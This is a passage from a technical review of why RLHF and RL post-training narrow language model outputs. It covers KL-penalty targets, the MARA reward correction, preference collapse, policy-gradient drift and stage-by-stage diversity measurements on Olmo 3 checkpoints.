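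Lowering β gives the raters' preferences more weight relative to the reference. With the 20% reference, A and B become equally likely at β = ln 1.5 / ln 4, or about 0.29, and below that A is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the general condition and tested it on a toy problem with two good regions. One region had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the preferred region changes at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

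The range of β in which both answers keep a decent share can be small. In the Saturday example where the reference gives A 20%, the target gives A 27% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. With more than two answers, there may be no β that gives every good answer a decent share, because the β that makes two answers equally likely can differ from pair to pair.

If two answers have the same reward, the second term of the ratio formula is zero, so their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model for any value of β. This is common in training on verifiable tasks such as mathematics, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the target does too, even with a lower penalty.

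GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way in which the objective produces collapse by design, but it is a different kind of failure from reward sharpening. The target is exactly as varied as the reference model among correct answers. The objective removes the wrong answers, which may have made up much of the reference model's variety, and keeps any narrowness from earlier training. If a finished model's correct answers are less varied than its reference model's, the equal-reward result can't be the explanation.

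### A forward-KL penalty

An obvious response is to reverse the penalty and use KL(π_ref || π), which ought to protect rare answers because it is infinite if the policy drops one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact solution in this case belongs to a different family:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's share grows as its reward approaches Λ.

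In the Saturday example with an even reference, this gives A 60% at β = 1, as before, and 89% at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under the usual reverse penalty. The forward penalty narrows the target more gently because B's share falls roughly in proportion to β, while under the reverse penalty it falls exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.001, B gets 0.1% under the forward penalty and around 10^−176 under the reverse penalty. But giving A 99.9% is still narrow when 40% of raters would choose B. When two answers have equal rewards, the forward penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between them, as the reverse penalty does.

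GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target distribution. The usual intuition that minimising forward KL makes a model cover every mode therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the penalty.

### Correcting the reward

The ratio formula also suggests a repair. Two answers end up equally likely when the difference in their rewards exactly cancels the difference in their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that this holds for all good answers, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It has three steps in each training batch:

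1. Choose a threshold τ, above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y by r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

MARA adds a bonus to the reward for good answers that have low probability under the reference model, just large enough to offset that low probability. It needs no outside measure of diversity, and the reference probabilities are already computed for the KL penalty.

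If both answers pass the threshold with the 80% reference at β = 1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward. B gets A's reward plus ln 4, which cancels the reference model's 4-to-1 preference for A and makes the target 50/50. The target is also 50/50 at any other β. The raters' 60/40 split is lost because MARA treats all answers above the threshold as equally good. If the threshold falls between the two rewards, only A passes and the target stays at 86%. MARA doesn't represent how opinion is divided, so it seems best suited to tasks where an answer is either good enough or not, such as proposing candidate molecules.

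GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a toy task with two correct answers and on creative question answering. For the second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used a reward model to score the answers. The threshold was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard RL algorithms, and sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. In the table, the test reward comes from a second reward model not used in training, and the last column estimates how many of the ten answers are distinct in substance.

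| | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best test rewards and the highest n-gram diversity, but it did not improve embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning. All four trained versions scored below the starting model on that measure. The reverse-KL version of MARA scored lowest, although the differences among the four are within the standard errors of 0.008 to 0.009.

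The gains in n-gram diversity are weak evidence. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording can become more varied while meaning narrows, and GRPO and RLOO also raised the n-gram score here. The count of distinct answers is more informative. Forward-KL MARA beat RLOO by 0.74 answers out of ten, about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two samples are independent. The reverse-KL version, to which most of the theory applies, gained only 0.26 over RLOO, which could easily be noise.

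The embedding score may have stayed flat because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts. An idea that the model can phrase in a thousand good ways therefore gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one good phrasing. Another possible reason is that the theory describes a finished optimisation, while the experiment trained for three epochs.

Results from drug discovery follow a similar pattern. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an RL algorithm for language models that write molecules as strings of characters, and allowed each method 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found slightly more unique molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80 than REINVENT did (6,834 against 6,569). Its molecules did not cover more structurally different groups, scoring 59 (standard deviation 8) on a measure of this coverage, against 67 (standard deviation 3) for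 REINVENT.

### Preference collapse

Reward sharpening distorts the raters' preferences when β is too small, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the target is biased even when β = 1 and the reward model is perfect. The cause is the reference model, which moves the 60% in the Saturday example up to 86% or down to 27%. When the reference model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, the target does too, almost regardless of the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*. At β = 1, the target gives A 99.3% if the reference gives it 99%, and 1.5% if the reference gives it 1%.

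Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects, both of which used trained raters.

To see how often the extreme case arises, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt and computed the first answer's share of their combined probability under the reference model. They used two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs the share was close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were spread more evenly. They don't know the exact cause, but suspect the length of the answers. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

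If length is the cause, the finding shows less about minority opinions than the name "preference collapse" implies. A model can recommend a film in thousands of sentences of different lengths. Any one of them may be much more or much less likely than a particular sentence recommending a hike, even if the model recommends films and hikes equally often. The experiment compares pairs of texts, so it doesn't measure how often the model takes each side of a question.

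Xiao and colleagues also looked for a penalty that would make the target match the raters. They define a *preference matching* policy as one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which for the Saturday question means 60% A. They then replace the KL penalty by an unknown function R(π(y)) and ask which functions have the matching policy as their exact solution. Setting the derivatives to zero leads to a differential equation, πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, whose solutions are

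R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

where C₁ and C₂ may depend on the prompt. The two constants only add a fixed amount to the objective, so the only part that matters is −log π, and its average over the policy is the entropy. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy, reproduces the raters' split.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the global optimum, and that the Bradley-Terry model, extended to many answers, describes the raters correctly. Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

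The relation to the ordinary penalty becomes clearer if we split the KL term in two:

−KL(π || π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers

The first part favours variety, and the second favours answers that the reference model finds likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) blames the loss of diversity on the KL penalty doing both jobs with one weight. It proves that, when groups of raters disagree, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude, and it proposes a separate weight for each part. GX-Chen and colleagues give the exact solution when the ordinary penalty has an extra entropy bonus of strength η:

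target ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

With the 80% reference and β = η = 1, A's share falls from 86% to 71%. With β = 0 and η = 1, the reference model no longer affects the result, and A gets 60%, which is Xiao and colleagues' matching policy. An entropy bonus doesn't prevent the reward from sharpening the distribution. With β = 0 and η = 0.1, A is back at 98%.

Dropping the reference model altogether works badly with real text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its answers stopped reading like natural language. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. This is probably because almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model that wasn't trained on gibberish may score it too highly. There are so many of these strings that even a small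 probability for each adds up.

Their practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold α, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They trained it on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. To measure success they used a *matching divergence*, which compares the policy's split between two answers with the reward model's split and is zero when they agree. The results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 were:

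| | Matching divergence | Entropy | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 2.23 | 1.05 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.56 | 10.73 | 256 |

The matching divergence fell by 29% at best, and by up to 41% for OPT-1.3B. This is the quantity Xiao and colleagues set out to improve, although 1.57 is still far from zero. Entropy also fell for both models in every setting at β = 1, so an objective built around an entropy bonus produced less varied output than the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, makes the policy concentrate on answers above α. The answers also more than doubled in length, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and no larger models were tested.

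Matching the raters' preferences and preserving diversity are different goals, and a policy can get closer to one while getting further from the other. If 95% of raters preferred hikes, a policy that matched them perfectly would have little diversity.

### Comparing the target with human answers

The target need not be narrower than what people would say. If the reference model chooses A 40% of the time and β = 1, its odds of 2 to 3 cancel the raters' odds of 3 to 2, and the target is 50/50, slightly broader than the raters' own split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the target is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the human responses. People's preferences can also differ from the responses they would give. If 60% of people prefer a hike when they see both options,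 perhaps only 10% would have thought of suggesting one.

The paper measures concentration by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. It splits the trained policy's excess over human answers into two parts. The first is the difference between the target and the human answers. If people answered A 60% of the time and B 40%, their collision probability would be 0.52, while the 86% target has one of about 0.76. That difference of roughly 0.24 comes from the objective, so collecting more data will not remove it. The second part is the difference between the trained policy and the target, which can shrink with more data, but only if the model has enough capacity and the optimisation converges.

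## Why training can end up narrower than its target

How far a trained policy is from its target depends on what the model can represent and how it learns. With a KL penalty, raising the objective lowers the policy's reverse KL to the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this holds for any set of policies training can choose from. If the target isn't in that set, the best available policy has the lowest reverse KL in the set but can be narrower than the target.

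### When the model can't represent its target

Reverse KL's reputation for dropping modes comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the model can only produce a single bell curve. It could cover one peak, or it could cover both with a curve centred at 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2.

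| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Curve on one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Curve across both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL is lower for the curve on one peak. That curve fits its peak almost perfectly, and leaving out the other half of the target adds only log 2 to the divergence. The wide curve has a higher reverse KL because it puts about a third of its probability in the valley between the peaks, where the target has very little. Forward KL is lower for the wide curve, as it was for the broad policy in the pet example.

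GX-Chen and colleagues got the textbook result from fits of this kind. When they replaced the bell curve with a flexible distribution that has a separate probability for every value, both directions of KL recovered both peaks. They conclude that the usual intuition applies only to restricted models, and they count language models among the flexible ones. Goodfellow had made much the same argument about GANs.

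Dymetman thinks that a language model usually can't represent its target exactly, and that a weak penalty then causes trouble. He considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β falls, the target approaches what he calls the *filtered model*: the reference model with its invalid answers removed and the valid ones in their old proportions. In his toy example there are five possible answers, three of them valid. The reference model gives the valid ones 10%, 22% and 18%, so the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. Two imperfect policies compete to approximate it:

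- A *faithful* policy keeps the filtered model's proportions but still gives 7% of its probability to invalid answers.
- A *concentrated* policy gives only 2% to invalid answers but 88% to a single valid one.

The concentrated policy's advantage on the training objective is its lead in valid answers minus β times its extra KL divergence from the reference model, or 0.05 − 0.78β. When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher, even though it is much further from the filtered model.

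Lowering β as far as 0.001 barely improves the target itself. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target's odds of a valid answer are the reference model's odds times e^(1/β). If half of the reference model's answers are valid, β = 0.22 gives a target with 99% valid answers. If only 1% are valid, β = 0.11 is enough. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired share of valid answers and calculating β from it. A β of 0.001 mostly changes how training ranks imperfect policies, because a tiny gain in validity then outweighs a large loss of variety.

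Dymetman supports this argument with toy models, which don't show how badly real language models fit their targets. The mechanism seems most plausible on hard tasks, where a model may carry out one type of solution reliably but often get several others wrong. It can't explain a loss of variety on tasks where the model could easily represent the target.

### Learning only from sampled answers

Even a fully flexible model has to reach its target through training. The usual method, *policy gradient*, raises the probability of sampled answers that scored above average, so the model learns nothing about answers it didn't sample. If training samples eight answers at a time, a good answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about one batch in 125, while a good answer with a probability of one half appears in nearly every batch.

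*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the effect. It considers a policy that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, without sampling noise. Write p for an outcome's probability and a for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

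rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) by its probability, so of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gains faster. Suppose valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, and the policy starts with 30% on valid answer A, 20% on valid answer B and 50% on invalid answers. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A's score inside the network (its *logit*) rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10.

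If we follow the formula until 99% of answers are valid, the ratio of A to B grows from 1.5 to about 4.8, so A makes up about 83% of the valid answers, compared with 60% in the filtered model. As errors disappear, the advantages shrink towards zero and the ratio grows more and more slowly, but it never stops growing. These figures come from the formula, not from a trained model, but they show that the training path can narrow a policy even when nothing is random and the model is flexible enough.

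The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable under expected reward and that regularisation only delays it. The second claim is too strong for penalised training, because the penalised objective has a single optimum, which is the target. When a policy overproduces an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's value, but this correction can be very weak. Suppose the target gives A 80% and B 20%, but the policy has drifted to 99% and 1%. The penalty then raises the value of B above that of A by β · (ln 99 − ln 4), or about 3.2β. At β = 0.001 this is 0.003, while a valid answer gets a reward of 1. The policy also samples B only once in a hundred answers, so it rarely gets the correction.

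The proposed remedy is *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each outcome's reward by an estimate of its probability. The algorithm estimates this probability by counting how often the outcome occurs in the current group of samples. The probability then cancels out of the update, and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

The researchers tested the scaling on a grid where the policy starts in one corner, moves one step at a time and receives a reward based on where it stops. In the two-dimensional version, the reward has four equally high peaks. Standard GRPO and a competing method put most of their probability on one peak, while GRPO with the scaling covered all four. The distance between the policy's distribution and the ideal one fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

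The path training took may not be the only cause of the collapse onto one peak. All the methods had an entropy bonus, and such bonuses usually apply to individual moves. This favours squares that can be reached by many routes, so the target itself may have been lopsided.

The scaling also works only when outcomes repeat. If a policy writes eight essays and no two are identical, each has an estimated probability of one eighth, so the scaling changes nothing. To apply it to essays, someone first has to decide which ones count as the same outcome.

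### Drift among equally good answers

Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference model's proportions. Dymetman shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, every mixture of valid answers has the same expected reward, so a policy that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as one that preserves all the reference model's variety among valid answers. Some developers now drop the penalty when they train on verifiable tasks because they say it holds back long reasoning.

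A policy can keep changing even after all its answers are valid. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* for a simple form of policy gradient that gives every valid answer a reward of 1 and has no penalty, which makes it equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own valid answers. They show that the policy's expected KL divergence from an even spread over the valid choices never falls from one step to the next, even at 100% accuracy.

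Training can drift toward one of two valid answers by chance. Each update raises the logit of the sampled answer and lowers the other's. At 50/50, the gap between the two logits moves by the step size η in one direction or the other, and either move makes the policy less even. At 90/10, the gap widens by 0.2η nine times out of ten and narrows by 1.8η one time out of ten. The average change is zero in both cases, but the average size of the updates shrinks as one answer approaches 100%, so a policy that drifts to an extreme tends to stay there. Chance alone can similarly leave a small population with only one variant of a gene. The starting point matters because an answer that begins with most of the probability is already closer to 100%.

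Wang and colleagues tested this on a simplified planning task, in which a model earns a reward of 1 for finding a valid path between two points in a network of 100 points. They first trained a one-layer transformer to imitate ten example paths for each pair of points, then applied policy gradient. To measure diversity, they sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the distinct correct ones. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, and the count kept falling until the model gave only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs rose at first but fell again as diversity disappeared. With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths but made more errors on the training pairs, and stronger penalties increased both the number of paths and the errors.

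Penalised training can stop only where each possible next step has either its probability under the exact solution or a probability of zero. Steps at zero stay there, even if the target includes them, because the policy never samples them. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but with only a few thousand samples, a probability of one in a billion has practically the same effect.

Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each possible next step instead of making rewarded steps more likely. All correct next steps have the same value, so their scores converge and the model keeps many paths. The model even learned well from paths sampled by an older model, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when it got a reward only for the finished path instead of feedback on every step.

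The drift theorem doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of each group of sampled answers. If every answer in a group is valid, all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model. So drift can happen only while some groups still contain errors. On a hard task, this could last throughout training.

### The one-or-two experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that nearly separates the effect of the training path from the effect of the target. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and print it in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model for about 500 steps at penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.03, with several random seeds for each.

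Most runs learned to give valid answers nearly every time. All but one of the ordinary runs also ended up printing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, the reward correction described in the previous section, many runs printed 1 and 2 about equally often.

Limited capacity can't explain this result, since the same model can produce both numbers in the MARA runs. Reward sharpening can't explain it either, because both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s for every β. This holds for the total probability of each answer even if the model writes reasoning first. If 80% of the base model's valid answers were 1, a policy that reached its target would still print 2 one time in five.

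The target could be as narrow as the trained policies only if the base model almost never printed 2. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the base model favoured 1 but give no figure, and two of their results suggest that the preference was not that extreme. Most ordinary runs ended on 1, so some apparently ended on 2. The target can't have caused this, because it always ranks the two numbers as the base model does, with 1 ahead of 2. Policies trained with MARA also sampled 2 often enough to learn from it, even though MARA's bonus applies only to answers that the policy samples.

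The training path therefore caused all of the narrowing in the runs that ended on 2, and probably much of it in the others. The target still had some influence, because MARA changes only the rewards, and only slightly. At β = 0.03, with a base model that favours 1 by four to one, the bonus for printing 2 would be about 0.04. That small bonus was enough to keep both numbers in many runs, perhaps because it started to act before the policy had stopped sampling 2. Without the base model's probabilities, we can't say how much of the narrowing came from the path and how much from the target.

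GX-Chen and colleagues use the experiment to show the benefit of a better target, but its results illustrate at least as well how far a policy can end up from its target.

### Would forward KL preserve more variety?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, which it says reinforces the first high-reward solution the policy finds. But we'd expect learning only from sampled answers to reinforce whatever the policy finds first, with or without a KL term. The paper proposes DMPO, which builds a target distribution over each group of answers and approximates forward KL to it. If the group comes from the current policy, as it does in GRPO, DMPO can rebalance the answers in the group but can't bring back answers that the policy no longer gives.

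Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, make the most detailed case for forward KL. They put questions that the starting model answers correctly in at least six of eight attempts (seven for their stronger models) into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest into an exploration set. On the exploration set, training maximises reward with no divergence term. On the near-perfect set, training instead aims to keep the policy close to the starting model, using a stored correct answer to each question. One version uses forward KL for this, and another uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence.

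Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, was trained to write database queries in SQL, then tested on Bird, which matches the training data; on Spider, a set of queries from other domains; and on mathematics. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is right, and "greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. The last column averages scores for 8 to 64 attempts over six mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and neither had a KL term in these runs.

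| | Bird, greedy | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, every method raised the chance that a single answer was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 was (Pass@16). The forward- and reverse-KL versions had almost the same Pass@16, and both scored higher than the methods without a KL term. So the reverse KL penalty seems to have slowed the narrowing on the task the model trained for, and is unlikely to have caused it.

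The forward-KL and JS versions did much better on tasks the model was not trained on. After SQL training with reverse KL, the model lost about 12 points on mathematics, while the forward-KL version lost nothing. Li and colleagues describe this as protection against forgetting, which fits the data better than a claim about diversity. Pass@k can't distinguish forgetting from lost diversity, because it falls both when a model repeats one wrong solution and when it has forgotten how to solve the problem.

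The differences were smaller when the training was on mathematics instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model, averaged 65.4 on seven mathematics tests before RL, 67.7 after GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with JS. Llama averaged 55.1 before RL and got worse with every method, falling to 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward does not produce a forward-KL gradient. Their objection to forward KL doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' method on the near-perfect set, where there is no reward and the policy minimises forward KL to a fixed distribution. As in supervised fine-tuning, the policy in effect trains on example answers, in this case correct ones that the starting model gave earlier. Because these answers are stored rather than sampled from the policy, the policy continues to learn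 from a solution even after it has stopped producing it.

The rows of the table differ in more than the direction of the KL. The forward-KL version also takes its answers from a different model and leaves hard questions unrestricted. Varying α in the α-divergence, a family that approaches forward KL as α rises, comes closer to isolating the effect of the divergence. As α went from 0.2 to 0.8, Pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird and from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider. Li and colleagues predict a change in this direction, but the increase on Bird is too small to explain much of the loss from 75.0.

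In principle, minimising forward KL could make a policy match the filtered model. Dymetman, who has worked on this approach with Kruszewski and colleagues, points out that reverse KL can't be usefully computed here. It is always infinite, because the filtered model gives invalid answers a probability of zero and any ordinary language model gives them some probability. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite, and a developer could minimise it by sampling from the reference model, keeping the valid answers and fine-tuning on them. If one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is valid, each training example takes about a thousand attempts.

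Keeping the starting model's variety also limits how much the policy can improve. When Li and colleagues applied the JS term to all 8,958 training questions, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, slightly above the starting model, but greedy accuracy was 57.4, below plain GRPO. They suggest that the policy learned to copy the one stored answer to each question, satisfying both the reward and the divergence term without learning anything new. When they applied the JS term only to the 692 questions (8%) that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, Pass@16 was 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider, with greedy accuracy of 61.4 and 75.4.

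## Which stages of post-training remove diversity

A small KL penalty and learning from sampled answers can both make a language model's outputs less varied, but only during preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already removed most of the variety, preference training can explain only the rest of the loss. Researchers have measured diversity after each stage to see how much each one removes.

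### The first stage-by-stage studies

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied two tasks using LLaMA 7B, an open-weight base model. For summarising Reddit posts, they trained a supervised model on about 120,000 posts with summaries, a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and an RLHF policy that started from the supervised model. For following instructions, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained in much the same way. Each model answered 500 prompts 16 times.

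RLHF made the answers to a single prompt substantially less varied than SFT alone did. Answers to different prompts also became more alike, but less so and only on some measures. But the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

Kirk and colleagues set the penalty strength β to 0.05 throughout. At that value, reward sharpening turns a 60/40 split among raters into odds of about 3,300 to 1, if the reward scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale and the supervised model gave both answers equal probability. The theory therefore predicts heavy narrowing, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the target and the training path.

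The comparison uses the supervised model as its baseline, so it doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed from LLaMA. This could be a lot in the instruction-following task, because the supervised model was trained on the outputs of a single model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled setup and distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected these two kinds of variety differently. That may be why the early dispute over text-davinci-003 was so hard to settle, since one side measured next-token entropy and the other judged whole poems.

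On reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that SFT removes diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that as a model's first answers became more accurate during SFT, the chance that at least one of k attempts was right fell rapidly. Neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement reversed the drop, which the paper attributes to probability converging on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question.

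The text-davinci-002 episode also suggests that preference optimisation isn't the only cause of lost diversity, because that model gave near-identical replies without any RLHF. Its training did include outputs that raters had given top marks, and keeping only such outputs is a mild kind of preference training. If one type of answer gets top marks 60% of the time and another 40%, this selection multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.5, as the penalised objective does at β = 1. One such round can't turn varied answers into a single reply with 99% probability unless raters almost never gave the alternatives top marks. So most of the narrowness probably came from the examples themselves or from fitting them too closely.

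*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write from different authors' perspectives. The paper attributes this loss to overfitting during alignment. However, comparing finished versions can't show which training step was responsible.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

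By 2026, different studies had blamed different stages. Karouzos and colleagues list DPO as the main culprit in a study of story writing, the reward step in one of creative tasks and SFT in one of reasoning. These studies also differed in their training data, so Karouzos and colleagues turned to the openly documented Olmo 3 family. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, all from the same base model:

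- **Base.** The starting point, with no post-training.
- **Think.** Three checkpoints, after SFT, DPO and RL. The SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct.** Three checkpoints, after the same three stages. SFT used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
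- **RL-Zero.** Six models that went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions about contested values. Each model answered each prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much mean embedding distance, a measure of variety in meaning, changed at each stage. The changes are percentages of the base model's score, averaged over all tasks.

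| | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, falls from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for Think and Instruct. DPO, the only stage that trains on preferences, accounts for very little of Think's drop and about a third of Instruct's.

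In Think, SFT removed 45% to 80% of the base model's diversity on every task. In Instruct, the effect of DPO depended on how much diversity SFT had left. On the seven tasks where SFT had removed 47% or more, DPO removed only another 2 to 15 points. On seven of the other eight, DPO removed 19 to 63 points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DPO raised diversity by 21 points and the RL stage then removed 37, the largest loss at any RL stage.

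Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not the final level. They think DPO removed little variety from Think because little was left. DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining variety but only 11% of Think's, which fits the idea that Think had nearly reached a floor.

Although SFT minimises forward KL, it covers only the modes of its examples, and its loss does nothing to preserve outputs that the examples lack. Two teacher models with similar training histories probably answer most questions in similar ways, so a student that matches them well will also give a narrow range of answers.

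### What the Olmo comparison leaves open

The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the −38 in the table measures the change from the base model, not the change during that step. With the base model's diversity set at 100, diversity falls to 38 after Think's SFT, rises to 62 after Instruct's, then falls to 39 after DPO and 34 after RL. Instruct's SFT therefore restored about 40% of the diversity lost in Think's. Its broader data are the likely reason, but Karouzos and colleagues note that the recovery could also reflect how a collapsed model responds to any retraining. Applying Instruct's SFT directly to the base model might have left diversity above or below 62.

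The two data sets differ in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's examples include function calling and have no reasoning traces. Its DPO stage used more pairs, some judged by a GPT model. A clean test would vary only the number of teachers, and Karouzos and colleagues leave this kind of experiment to future work.

Olmo 3's RL stage also differs from the one Kirk and colleagues studied, because it uses verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. We therefore can't use the small changes of +4 and −5, or RL-Zero's 93%, to estimate how much diversity classic RLHF removes.

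Another weakness of RL-Zero's high figure is that most of these models didn't learn much. On GSM8K they answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A training run that barely changes a model's behaviour will also preserve the variety of its outputs.

One RL-Zero model, trained on code for longer than the others, raised its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers as a whole were still as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were about as similar to each other as Think's, with an average distance of 0.124 against 0.126 according to an encoder designed for code. Its extra variety compared with Think came mostly from incorrect programs. This is only one model on one task, but it makes it less convincing that skipping SFT preserves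 diversity, because RL on its own may also produce correct answers with little variety once it succeeds.

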